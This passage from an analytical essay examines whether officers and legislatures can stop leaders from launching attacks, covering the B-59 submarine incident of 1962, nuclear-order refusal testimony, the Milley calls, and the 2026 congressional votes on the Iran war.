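Vadim Orlov, then 25, led a group of radio-intercept specialists on B-59. He told his story to the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who published it in a newspaper in 1995 and in a book in 2002. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was also aboard. He answered the newspaper article in 1997, in *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, and died the following year. Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer, and Viktor Mikhailov, a navigator, later published recollections that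 the historian Serhii Plokhy used in *Nuclear Folly*. Ryurik Ketov commanded one of the other submarines, so his account of events on B-59 is second-hand.

| Witness | Order to ready the nuclear torpedo | Arkhipov's part | Position of the submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Given | One of two officers the captain consulted | Submerged |
| Arkhipov | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | On the surface |
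| Leonenko and Mikhailov | Given twice | Called down from the bridge to stop the preparations | Submerged, then on the surface |
| Ketov | Given | Called the captain back and calmed him | On the surface |

In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Savitsky loses his temper after an unusually strong explosion. He summons the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and orders him to ready it. "We will die, but we will sink them all," he shouts, adding that the war may already have started. He then consults Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decides to surface.

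The other versions describe a second alarm, either as well as the first or instead of it. Savitsky, Arkhipov and a signals officer had climbed to the bridge when an American plane flew low over them with its searchlights on. In Ketov's account (National Security Archive, 2022), Savitsky thought the plane was attacking and ordered an urgent dive and the preparation of the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below quickly because the signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. In Leonenko's version, which Peace News takes from Plokhy's book, Savitsky got below, and the signals officer following him got stuck with his searchlight.

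Gary Slaughter, the communications officer on the destroyer USS Cony, remembered sending the signal. His captain had told him to apologise for the plane's behaviour.

Witnesses also disagree about what the plane did. Arkhipov said that American aircraft fired more than 300 cannon shells near the submarine. Drent does not believe this, because the carrier's Tracker aircraft had no guns. Slaughter remembered a different type of plane, a Neptune, dropping incendiary devices to provide light for its cameras. A man who had just come up from a dark, overheated submarine could easily have mistaken these for gunfire.

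### What is established and what is not

It is certain that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo and that the American navy pursued it and made it surface on 27 October. Savitsky probably ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo at least once. Three men who were aboard said so, and two of them had jobs that would have put them close to the order. The submerged and surface versions can both be true, as Leonenko's and Mikhailov's accounts suggest.

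The evidence for the story is weaker than its fame might suggest. Burr and Blanton report that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Savitsky died before the story became public, and none of the three crew members was on the bridge to hear what he and Arkhipov said to each other. Leonenko's and Mikhailov's accounts appeared after Orlov's, which may have influenced their memories. M. P. Komarov, who wrote a Russian history of the submarines' voyage, warns that the submariners' memoirs are one-sided and aren't based on documents.

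The available documents do not settle the matter. A draft report by the commanders, written in December 1962 for a briefing in Moscow, mentions no incident on B-59. The National Security Archive concludes that the commanders meant to keep it secret. That is plausible, since reporting an incident could have ended Savitsky's career, but the draft would also mention no incident if none had happened.

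Arkhipov's talk is hard to interpret for the same reason. He was angry about the newspaper article, which he saw as part of an attempt to discredit the Soviet armed forces, but he did not deny its central claim. He said the captain might have dived without thinking after the first burst of fire, and that once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or past it. The others say something very close to this nearly happened, although Arkhipov attributed the pause to the searchlights, which blinded the captain until he could see that the fire was missing the submarine.

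The accounts also disagree on how close the crew came to firing. Ketov said the order the captain gave on the surface never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of *Nuclear Folly*, quotes Leonenko passing on an order to prepare for firing and describes Savitsky later ordering the crew to close the torpedo doors.

### Whose consent the captain needed

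In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire the nuclear torpedo, and Arkhipov was the one who refused. Peace News states the three-officer requirement as fact. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) says that the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, and that Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be aboard. Arms Control Wonk says the three agreed to vote, but notes that Plokhy does not confirm that they did so. Orlov's published account does not mention a vote. He says that Savitsky consulted the other two, which is much weaker than needing their consent.

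The written rules seem to have reserved the decision for Moscow. Drent compares Mozgovoi's book with one by Peter Huchthausen, a retired American naval officer. According to Mozgovoi, the crews could use the nuclear torpedo only on a special order from the minister of defence. Huchthausen describes an admiral telling the officers before they sailed that they could use it if the Americans attacked. But in his book, one of the captains also opens secret instructions that match Mozgovoi's version. Drent finds the admiral's briefing less credible, partly because Huchthausen tells it in imagined dialogue. The National Security Archive, however, accepts that the captains had spoken instructions to use the weapon if an American attack holed the submarine.

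Burr and Blanton retell an incident on another of the submarines, B-130, that supports the stricter rule. While American destroyers were dropping charges, its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one. The officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo warned him that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov told his subordinates that he did not intend to use it, and he seems to have given the order to impress the political officer. A fifth submarine, B-75, carried two nuclear torpedoes and had instructions to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapons if they came under attack, which looks much more like predelegation.

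Savitsky most likely had no formal authority to fire the nuclear torpedo, but he may have believed that an attack would give him that authority. That belief would have been dangerous because he was out of contact with Moscow and thought a war might have begun, which are roughly the circumstances in which Eisenhower's instructions allowed American commanders to act alone. Neither Orlov nor Arkhipov mentions a code that Moscow had to send before the torpedo would work, so the main safeguards seem to have been the rules and the other men on board.

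The B-59 incident is therefore some evidence that having a second senior officer present helps, whether or not the rules required his consent, but it is poor evidence that a formal shared-key rule worked.

### How much depended on Arkhipov

B-59 carried a second senior officer because the brigade commander had spread his staff among the four submarines. That officer happened to be Arkhipov, and a more excitable man might have agreed with the captain, Savitsky. Arkhipov held the same rank as Savitsky and was the brigade's chief of staff, so he could contradict him more easily than a lieutenant could have.

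If the surface version is right, the outcome depended more on where people were standing. Arkhipov could correct Savitsky because he was still on the bridge and saw the signal. If the stairway had been clear and he had also gone below, he might have known no more than Savitsky did. The outcome also depended on the Cony's commander deciding to send an apology.

At a conference in Havana in 2002, Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. That claim depends on guesses about what would have happened without Arkhipov. The officer in charge of the torpedo might have objected, as his counterpart on B-130 did. Savitsky might have calmed down on his own while the crew dived and took aim, and if Orlov is right, he had already changed his mind once that day. Orlov thought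 the greater danger was an accident involving exhausted men and failing equipment.

If the torpedo had exploded among the American ships, nuclear war would have been very likely. A retired American admiral told Burr that the United States would have made a "nuclear counter-response", and American carriers had nuclear depth charges. But the president and his advisers would still have had to decide what to attack next. Arkhipov probably helped to prevent a catastrophe, though nobody can show that he was the last barrier to one.

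The incident is also weaker evidence against premise 3 than it first appears. Savitsky was an exhausted captain who had misread a signal, and Arkhipov gave him information that changed his mind. Nobody on B-59 had to refuse an order from Moscow. The same information would not have stopped a leader who understood the situation and still wanted to attack.

### The U-2 over Cuba

Earlier the same day, other Soviet officers did use force without Moscow's permission when they shot down Major Anderson's U-2 over Cuba. Air-defence crews had been tracking the plane, and two generals, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, wanted to shoot it down before it could leave with pictures of Soviet positions. They could not reach their commander, General Issa Pliyev, so they gave the order themselves.

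Arms Control Wonk notes that firing the anti-aircraft missile was against standing orders. The missile was conventional, and its crew needed no code from Moscow to fire it. Although the act could have started a war, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, later gave the command in Cuba only a mild rebuke, telling it that it had been too hasty.

Two senior officers had to make this decision together, much as a shared-key rule would require, but this requirement did not restrain them. Both expected an American attack soon and saw the plane as preparation for it. A second person with the same information and fears may simply agree. On B-59, Arkhipov made a difference because he had noticed something the captain had missed.

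Moscow kept tighter control of the nuclear weapons in Cuba. After Kennedy's speech of 22 October, Khrushchev's government told its commanders there not to use them without a direct order. The officers obeyed, but nobody had attacked them. If the Americans had invaded, Soviet officers might have had to decide whether to keep obeying as their troops died and they lost contact with Moscow.

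## When officers refuse or delay an order

On B-59, Arkhipov did not have to refuse an order from above. Premise 3 faces a harder test when a leader gives a genuine order that an officer thinks is wrong. The officer can obey, refuse, or ask questions and hope that the leader reconsiders. American law protects a refusal only if the order is unlawful, and many orders that could start a disastrous war are lawful.

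### What the law requires

American service members can go to prison for refusing a lawful order or for obeying an unlawful one. According to Knight-Boyle, disobeying a lawful order in peacetime can bring a dishonourable discharge and up to five years' confinement, and in wartime the maximum penalty is death. Feaver told senators in 2017 that officers presume an order is legal if it comes down the chain of command from competent authority. Anyone who refuses therefore risks punishment if a court-martial later finds the order lawful.

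The duty to refuse is clearest when an order is manifestly unlawful, meaning that a person of ordinary sense would recognise it as criminal. The standard example is the massacre at My Lai in 1968, when American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Lieutenant William Calley said he had been following orders, but a court-martial convicted him of murder. A soldier could see without secret intelligence that shooting those villagers was a crime. The legality of bombing a command bunker near a city is much harder to judge, because it depends on what is in the bunker, how many civilians live nearby and how much the attack would achieve.

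An attack can pass these legal tests and still lead to disaster, because the rule that civilian harm must be proportionate does not cover the risk that the enemy will widen the war in response. In October 1962 the Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb missiles, aircraft and other military targets in Cuba. A pilot would have had little basis in the law of armed conflict for refusing to fly, even though the attack might have led Soviet commanders to use nuclear weapons that American leaders did not know they had.

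### What General Kehler could not say

On 14 November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's nuclear authority. Its chairman, Bob Corker, said that neither chamber's foreign relations committee had met on the subject since 1976. President Trump had recently threatened North Korea with "fire and fury". Senator Chris Murphy said members feared that Trump was unstable enough to order a nuclear strike against the national interest.

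In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee transcript *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, agreed that the military must refuse an illegal nuclear order, even from the president. He said he would have judged the legality of such an order himself, even if the White House had told him it was lawful. He conceded that this would mean "a very difficult conversation".

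Senator Ron Johnson asked Kehler about an order that had skipped the usual discussions. Kehler did not think this alone would make the order illegal, but he said he would have responded, "I have a question about this," and that he was not ready to proceed. When Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler said, "I do not know exactly," and added that the situation had fortunately never arisen.

Senator Todd Young asked what legal standard an officer would apply and what the president could do about a refusal. Neither Kehler nor Brian McKeon, a lawyer and former acting under secretary of defense, could state a precise standard. McKeon pointed out that such cases would rarely reach a court. He said the president would probably first have the defense secretary order the commander to comply and, if that failed, could replace either of them. McKeon expected this to cause a constitutional crisis,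 but he mentioned no rule that would prevent the president from replacing them.

Pentagon lawyers have already reviewed the prepared strike options in the president's book, so none should be plainly illegal. That review also makes refusal harder, because an officer who objected to an option would have to argue that a plan the lawyers had approved was unlawful in the present circumstances.

An officer might object instead that the president had no authority to start the war. McKeon argued that Congress would have to authorise any war the United States started with Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Kehler agreed that legal authority was one thing officers would consider. But reasonable lawyers disagree about how far a president can go without Congress, so an order to start a war is seldom manifestly unlawful on this ground. In February 2026, American officers carried out the order to attack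 Iran, one of the countries McKeon had named.

### General Hyten's answer

Four days after the hearing, General John Hyten, Kehler's second successor, discussed the question at a conference in Canada. He said that he and his colleagues talked about it often and that "we're not stupid people", according to the transcript (Halifax International Security Forum, 2017). He added that they trained in the law of armed conflict every year and that an officer who carried out an unlawful order could spend the rest of his life in jail.

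Hyten said that handling an illegal order from the president was "not that complicated." He said he would tell the president that the order was illegal, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options together.

Hyten described something closer to a negotiation than a refusal, and it could still end in an attack. This matches the Congressional Research Service's expectation that legal doubts would usually change an order. A smaller attack might prevent some deaths and even keep a war from spreading, but Hyten was not offering to stop a president who wanted to strike.

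Hyten's account also assumed that the president would accept his legal advice. A commentator for The Intercept (2017) asked why Trump would not fire Hyten and appoint a more compliant general. The commentator also worried about an order that was legal, which Hyten's answer did not cover.

### Schlesinger and Nixon's last days

Nobody has publicly tested a refusal of a nuclear order, so discussions often turn to two occasions when senior officials supposedly prepared to obstruct a president. The first was in the summer of 1974, when Richard Nixon was about to resign over Watergate. In the usual version, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was so alarmed by Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to check any nuclear launch order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger.

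Defense Secretary James Schlesinger is said to have told commanders in 1974 to check with him before carrying out a nuclear order from President Nixon, but the evidence is thin. On 22 August 1974, two weeks after Nixon announced his resignation, the Washington Post reported that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had "kept a close watch" for orders outside the normal chain of command. The passage that Pearls and Irritations quotes from the story refers to military units and does not mention nuclear weapons. The historian Gil Troy suspects that Schlesinger leaked the story himself. According to TIME, the official who was the story's source called the concern "hypothetical".

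Schlesinger later said that he had spoken to General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. According to Taylor, Schlesinger told Brown in July that every order from the White House had to come to him "directly, immediately upon receipt". Brown instead pointed to the normal process, which he said would stop a president from secretly ordering troops into action because such orders had to go through a Pentagon command centre.

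History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* rejects the story, arguing that Schlesinger was its only source and that no document or other official supports him. Brown did send commanders a message on 8 August advising greater vigilance. A message in Schlesinger's name the next day only promised the new president, Gerald Ford, the department's loyalty. General Bruce Palmer, who received it, found even that insulting, because he thought American officers needed no reminder of civilian supremacy.

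Some journalists reply that Schlesinger would never have risked putting such an instruction in writing. That is plausible, but it makes the story almost impossible to disprove. Historians in the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office accept that Schlesinger made sure Nixon gave the military no improper orders in his final days in office.

Schlesinger may well have said something like this to Brown, but the claim about nuclear orders is less certain than the claim about troops. If he only asked to see orders to troops, he was mostly restating the ordinary chain of command, which already ran through him. But a president could give a nuclear order without Schlesinger's agreement, and Knight-Boyle notes that officers would have had no obligation to follow his instruction. Nixon never gave such an order, so the episode cannot show whether they would have waited.

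### Milley's calls to China

The second case involves General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs at the end of Trump's first term. Milley called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, and again on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol. The calls became a scandal in September 2021, when *Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, described them as secret. DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021) summarises the book's most serious claim, that Milley had promised to warn China first if he received an order to attack.

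Milley defended himself before a Senate committee that month. In Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021), he says that American intelligence had picked up Chinese fears of an attack, that he was certain Trump did not intend one, and that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had directed him to make the October call. Eight people sat in on that call and 11 on the January one. Milley also says he told Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, about the January call soon afterwards. His opening statement did not mention a promise to warn Li.

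Christopher Miller, who was acting defense secretary by January, told Fox News that he had not authorised the calls and that Milley should resign. The two accounts could both be true, since Milley said only that he had coordinated the January call with Miller's staff and briefed Miller later.

By Milley's account, the calls were meant to prevent China from attacking out of mistaken fear and did not obstruct the president. A promise to warn Li would have been much harder to defend, because it could have exposed American forces and defeated a lawful order. James Joyner of the Marine Corps University made a similar distinction in *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?* (Greenberg and Jacobson, 2021). He thought it was sound for Milley to reassure Li in front of other officials, but "highly inappropriate" if Milley had said he would refuse an order to attack.

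### Milley's meeting about nuclear orders

Later on 8 January, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called Milley to ask whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. In a memorandum for Congress, *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, Milley (2021) says he told her that the president had sole authority but "doesn't launch them alone". He repeatedly assured her that there was no chance of an illegal launch. The system could not support so strong a promise, since Kehler had been unable to say what would happen after a refusal.

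After the call, Milley gathered the vice-chairman, a watch officer from the command centre and other senior staff to review the launch procedures. According to *Peril*, he told them that only the president could give the order, but that Milley had to be involved. Milley's memorandum says he was in the "chain of communication" as the president's adviser, not in the chain of command. He denied trying to change the process or usurp anyone's authority.

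Senator Marco Rubio, then the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, called for President Biden to fire General Mark Milley. Rubio said that Milley's behaviour threatened "to tear apart our nation's longstanding principle of civilian control", but Biden kept Milley on.

Scholars of civil-military relations told Greenberg and Jacobson that whether the meeting was proper depended on what Milley had said. Lindsay Cohn of the Naval War College said a president could lawfully bypass the chairman and give the order directly to the head of Strategic Command. Feaver thought an order given without the chairman's involvement should raise "red flags" and prompt officers to investigate.

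The phrase in *Peril* could mean that Milley was telling his staff to make sure he was on the call, which would protect his chance to advise the president. It could also mean that they should wait for his agreement, in which case he was claiming a veto he did not have. Trump gave no nuclear order, so this case offers no evidence that an informal arrangement would have stopped one.

### The video about illegal orders

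In November 2025, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, and five other Democratic members of Congress released a video addressed to American troops. All six had served in the military or in intelligence. "Our rules are clear. You can refuse illegal orders," Kelly said (Michigan Public, 2026).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the statements seditious. In January he sent Kelly a letter of censure, writing that the senator had "undermined the chain of command" and "counseled disobedience", according to NTD's *Appeals Court Appears Likely to Reject Hegseth’s Claim Against Sen. Kelly* (2026). He also began proceedings that could have reduced Kelly's retirement rank and pay. Kelly sued. On 10 February the administration failed to indict lawmakers over the video, according to the chronology in States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026).

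Two days later, Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the Pentagon from punishing Kelly, ruling that it had violated his freedom of speech. The administration appealed. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reported that two of the three appeal judges seemed likely to side with Kelly at a hearing on 7 May. They doubted that the video had encouraged anyone to disobey a lawful order. Reason (2026) reported that the third judge, Karen Henderson, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. She noted that a senator's words might be especially influential, and that retired officers remain subject to court-martial.

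Kelly's statement was, if anything, milder than the law, which requires troops to refuse illegal orders. The administration still had some reason to worry about discipline. The lawmakers did not say which orders they had in mind, as Good Morning America (2026) pointed out, and a soldier who mistook an unwise order for an illegal one could end up in prison. Hegseth could have addressed this by explaining the difference between the two. Instead, he tried to punish a senator, which gave serving officers a reason to keep their own legal doubts to themselves. Leon's ruling might not protect them, because it concerned a retired officer and courts allow the military to restrict active-duty troops' speech.

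### Removing officers and lawyers

The administration had already begun replacing the people who might raise such doubts. In February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Hegseth announced the same evening that he was replacing the head of the navy, Admiral Lisa Franchetti, and the top uniformed lawyers of the army, navy and air force. He argued that a president should have the senior military team he wants, and said he did not want the lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders.

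Nevitt (2026) argues in *Can the Secretary of Defense Remove Admirals from a Promotion List?* that Hegseth's removal of officers from a navy promotion list raises legal questions that go far beyond those officers' careers. In October, Cassidy and Swick (2026) reported in *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* that Hegseth had said he would cut the number of generals and admirals by 20 per cent, despite concern in both parties. He had defended earlier cuts as a way to remove redundant posts and streamline the command.

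A president needs the power to dismiss officers. Truman could not have kept the Korean War limited if he had been unable to remove MacArthur. A smaller number of generals might also be adequate. Critics are more worried about how the administration chooses whom to remove. After the first dismissals, five former defense secretaries, including Jim Mattis, who had served under Trump, wrote to Congress that the dismissals raised questions about removing legal constraints on the president.

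The dismissal of the lawyers is the most relevant to premise 3. Both Kehler and Hyten relied on legal advice to distinguish an order they had to obey from one they had to refuse. An officer will find it much harder to refuse an order if his lawyer says it is lawful, and a lawyer who has seen his predecessor dismissed as a possible roadblock may be less willing to call it unlawful. It is hard to know how far this has happened. In August 2026, some commanders were still willing to object formally, in writing, to longer deployments, although they said they would comply.

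### Whether officers should block a lawful order

A general who secretly ignores a lawful order puts his own judgement above that of an elected president, even if he prevents a catastrophic war and most people would be glad of the result. Voters cannot remove a general for bad decisions about war, as they can a president. The next general to ignore an order might be blocking a ceasefire, and confidence in his own judgement would not show that he was right. MacArthur was as confident in his as any officer who ever wanted to prevent a war.

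Defenders of presidential power raise this objection, but so do people who want to limit it. Senator Ed Markey, who wants Congress to vote on any nuclear first strike, told the 2017 hearing that the country should not rely on generals to restrain a president.

Much of what officers can do is arguably compatible with civilian control. They can verify that an order is genuine, tell the president what they expect to happen, ask for a legal opinion, openly refuse an unlawful order or ask to be relieved of command. These actions leave the decision with the president. An officer who loses the order on purpose, or invents technical problems until the president gives up, takes that decision away, because the president cannot correct obstruction he does not know about.

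The reply is weaker when an order is lawful but disastrous. Some people would want an officer to refuse it anyway and accept the punishment. This is hard to argue with in the case of a nuclear first strike that could kill millions, since no rule about civilian control seems worth that many lives. But a government cannot sensibly rely on officers to break the law at the right moment as a safeguard. It would do better to give someone a legal power to refuse, as the proposals to require a second official's consent or a vote of Congress would.

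### Why refusal usually becomes delay

An open refusal leaves the president free to give the order to someone else. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the Justice Department's third-ranking official carried out the order that evening.

A leader who can keep replacing officers who refuse an order needs only one to agree. If half of all officers would refuse a particular order, and each decided independently, the chance that four in a row would refuse is only one in 16. A law requiring the consent of four officials would be a far stronger check, because any one of them could stop the order.

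A permanent replacement for the head of Strategic Command needs Senate confirmation, but a deputy could presumably take over in the meantime. An American commander who refuses the president has no other government to appeal to, unlike the British general Mike Jackson, who could appeal to his own government when he refused an American superior's order at Pristina in 1999.

The delay can still be valuable. If a president wanted to use nuclear weapons first, with no attack under way, even a few hours would give advisers time to argue, cabinet members time to threaten resignation and the president time to reconsider. A refusal could also alert people who would otherwise learn of the strike only afterwards. During an apparent missile attack, there might be no time to replace an officer who refused, and a few minutes' hesitation could decide the outcome. In a conventional war that a president has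 been planning for weeks, a refusal might only postpone the first strikes by a day.

Before a crisis begins, a president can avoid even that delay by removing officers who are likely to refuse. Premise 3 is therefore largely right about leaders determined to attack, at least in the United States. Officers have a better chance of stopping a leader who is confused, impulsive or badly informed, because he may change his mind while they are asking questions.

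## When a legislature must agree

Premise 4 is that governments inform or consult legislatures and allies about an attack but seldom ask for their consent. A legislature's power to stop a war depends heavily on when it votes. If a government needs approval before it can use force, a divided parliament prevents the attack by failing to agree. If the legislature can act only after the fighting has started, opponents need a majority to end the war, so a divided parliament lets it continue.

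Under Germany's fairly strict law, the government needs the approval of the Bundestag, the country's parliament, before it sends troops into combat abroad. In an emergency it may act first and seek approval afterwards, but it must bring the troops home if the Bundestag refuses.

The American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but Congress last used that power during the Second World War. Presidents have since relied on their own authority as commander in chief or asked Congress to authorise force, as both Presidents Bush did before fighting Iraq. President Trump did not seek authorisation before attacking Iran in February 2026.

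Approval beforehand does not guarantee careful thought. In August 1964 President Johnson asked Congress to support wider action in Vietnam. Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution within days, relying on the administration's account of two attacks on American ships, the second of which probably never happened. Only two members voted against the resolution, according to *The war powers resolution on the Iran war* (Jacobson, 2026).

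### The War Powers Resolution

Congress tried to recover some control in 1973, when it passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. A president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must end their use within 60 days unless Congress approves it, with up to 30 more days in an emergency. Section 5(c) also requires the president to remove the forces sooner if Congress directs it by concurrent resolution. Such a resolution does not go to the president, so simple majorities in both houses could stop a war without facing a veto.

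Ten years later, the Supreme Court cast serious doubt on section 5(c) in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case. The House of Representatives, acting alone, had overturned an official decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. No court has applied this ruling to section 5(c), but Anderson (2026) explains in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that most lawyers think the section is unconstitutional for the same reason.

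Later in 1983, Congress gave the Senate a fast procedure for joint resolutions to end hostilities. Joint resolutions have the force of law, but the president can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A president who wants to continue a war therefore needs the support of only 34 of the 100 senators. Trump vetoed joint resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, and Congress did not override either veto.

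Presidents have used the resolution's lack of a definition of "hostilities" to get around the 60-day limit, even though the limit applies without any vote. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because Libyan forces had little ability to return fire. In the Iran war the limit expired on 1 May 2026. Trump declared that hostilities had "terminated" with the ceasefire of 7 April, although the two sides still occasionally exchanged fire and a large American force remained in the region.

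### The votes of June 2026

By early June, seven joint resolutions on Iran had failed in the Senate and two concurrent resolutions had failed in the House, mostly on party lines. Anderson gives several reasons why a few Republicans then changed sides: the war had become less popular, the 60-day limit had passed, and some sitting Republicans had less reason to fear Trump after losing to challengers he backed.

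On 3 June the House voted by 215 to 208 to direct the president to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran, except those needed to defend the United States or an ally from imminent attack. Four Republicans joined the Democrats. The Senate agreed on 23 June, by 50 to 48, again with four Republicans in favour. Two other Republicans missed the vote, according to *On 10th attempt, Senate votes to stop Iran war*, and if both had voted against the resolution, it would have failed on a tie. It was the first time both houses had passed a concurrent resolution under section 5(c). Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Congress Passes Symbolic Iran War Rebuke to Trump* (2026) reported that Trump called the vote "poorly timed and meaningless".

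The next day Trump went to the Capitol and berated Republican senators. That night the Senate rejected a similar measure (Associated Press, *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them*, 2026). Senator Bill Cassidy, who had complained that a war supposed to last four weeks had lasted four months, changed his vote after the White House briefed him privately. Senator Rand Paul voted "present", saying this would give the president more leverage to negotiate peace. The second vote allowed Trump to announce that the Senate now supported him, although it did not repeal the previous day's resolution.

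When the Senate voted, the United States and Iran were negotiating under a preliminary agreement. In July, Trump declared the ceasefire over, restored the naval blockade and resumed bombing. According to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, the administration seems to be treating the renewed strikes as new hostilities with their own 60-day limit. If that is right, a president could fight indefinitely by pausing every couple of months.

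### Whether the resolution binds the president

The White House had argued in May, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), that concurrent resolutions lack the force of law under *Chadha* and that there were no hostilities left to end. It also objected that the exception for imminent attacks was too narrow, because a president might need to disrupt an attack while Iran was still preparing it.

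Demand Progress, an advocacy group opposed to the war, makes the opposite case in *H.Con.Res.86 Is a Binding Directive Under the War Powers Resolution & Constitution*. It argues that in *Chadha*, Congress was trying to take back a power it had given the executive by statute. But neither Congress nor the Constitution gave the president the power to attack Iran, it says, so section 5(c) only enforces an existing limit. The group also points out that no court has struck down the section.

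Both houses passed the Iran resolution, whereas the House acted alone in *Chadha*. But the Court also required Congress to present such measures to the president, and Congress did not present this one. If the war was illegal from the start, as the group mainly argues, Trump already had a duty to end it, and the resolution added little to that duty. The dispute then depends on whether a president may start such a war alone, which the courts have avoided deciding for decades.

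Anderson suggests that the resolution could have legal effects without being binding. Government lawyers often argue that Congress has accepted so many unauthorised uses of force that the practice has become part of the president's constitutional power. That argument is harder to make about a war that both houses have voted to end. Some judges have also said that they might hear a dispute over war powers if Congress and the president had reached a genuine impasse, and a formal resolution is good evidence of one. The resolution probably does not bind Trump by itself, but it would strengthen a lawsuit against him.

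Individual legislators have trouble showing standing, a personal right to sue, in such a lawsuit. In July two Democrats, John Larson and Gregory Meeks, therefore introduced a measure to make the Speaker, Mike Johnson, who had opposed the resolution itself, sue on behalf of the House. Meeks said that he believed the resolution was binding and that it was "time to settle that question in the courts", according to *Larson, Meeks File Resolution to Enforce War Powers Resolution in Court* (Rep. John B. Larson's office, 2026).

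### The elections and the budget

The House passed a second resolution on 23 July by 214 to 208, but a Senate measure failed the same day by 47 to 49, as NPR's *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war* reported. The Senate rejected another in September by one vote.

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, in elections that many treated as a verdict on the war. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 71 per cent of Americans, including 51 per cent of Republicans, wanted Congress to pass legislation to end it. But the new members do not take their seats until January, and on 19 November the existing Senate rejected yet another resolution by 51 to 48. Anderson (2026) notes in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that even the new majorities will fall far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. He expects Democrats to need a bill that Trump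 would find hard to veto.

An obvious way for Congress to stop a military campaign is to ban funding for it in a spending bill the president needs. In June 1973, Congress added an immediate ban on funds for bombing Cambodia to such a bill. Nixon vetoed it and the House failed to override him, but he still needed the money, so he accepted a ban that began on 15 August. The bombing stopped that day, more than four years after it had begun.

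In December 2026 Democrats were trying something similar. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, and Republicans needed some Democratic votes in the Senate to avoid a shutdown. ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump’s war in Iran* (2026) describes a proposal to ban spending on offensive operations against Iran, including the blockade, unless Congress authorised them. In return, Democrats would approve some of the money the administration wanted to replace munitions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said this seemed "pretty sensible", and White House officials joined the talks.

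Trump would still have to sign the bill, and he might claim that the ban did not cover the war, which he has repeatedly called defensive. But an official who spends money in ways Congress has forbidden breaks the law, which gives people inside the administration a reason to refuse. Few of them had such a clear reason to obey the June resolution.

### The Commons vote on Syria, 2013

A vote in Britain shows how much easier it is to stop an attack before it starts. On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States blamed Bashar al-Assad's government and prepared to bomb it, and Britain planned to take part.

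A British prime minister can legally go to war without asking Parliament. But Tony Blair let the House of Commons vote before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and by 2011 the government had accepted a convention that MPs should debate military action beforehand. In August 2013, David Cameron recalled Parliament from its summer break to debate military action in Syria. On 29 August, MPs defeated his motion by 285 to 272, with 30 of his own Conservatives voting against it. The motion promised a second vote before British forces joined any attack, so it would not itself have authorised one. Cameron told MPs that he understood their view and would act accordingly.

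Two days later President Obama surprised most of his advisers by announcing that he would ask Congress to authorise a strike, although he insisted he did not need its permission. He later gave the British vote as one of his reasons, along with doubts about what limited bombing could achieve. A Senate committee approved the attack by 10 to 7, but the House looked likely to reject it. On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote.

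The Commons vote stopped Britain from attacking and helped stop the United States, though Obama was already hesitant and might have found another reason to hold back. It is harder to say whether this was a good result. Syria surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals without a war, but Assad's forces used sarin again in 2017.

The check also depended on Cameron's willingness to ask Parliament. In April 2018 his successor, Theresa May, joined American and French strikes on Syria while Parliament was in recess, and MPs debated them afterwards. She argued that a debate beforehand would have endangered the operation.

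### Israel's smaller circle

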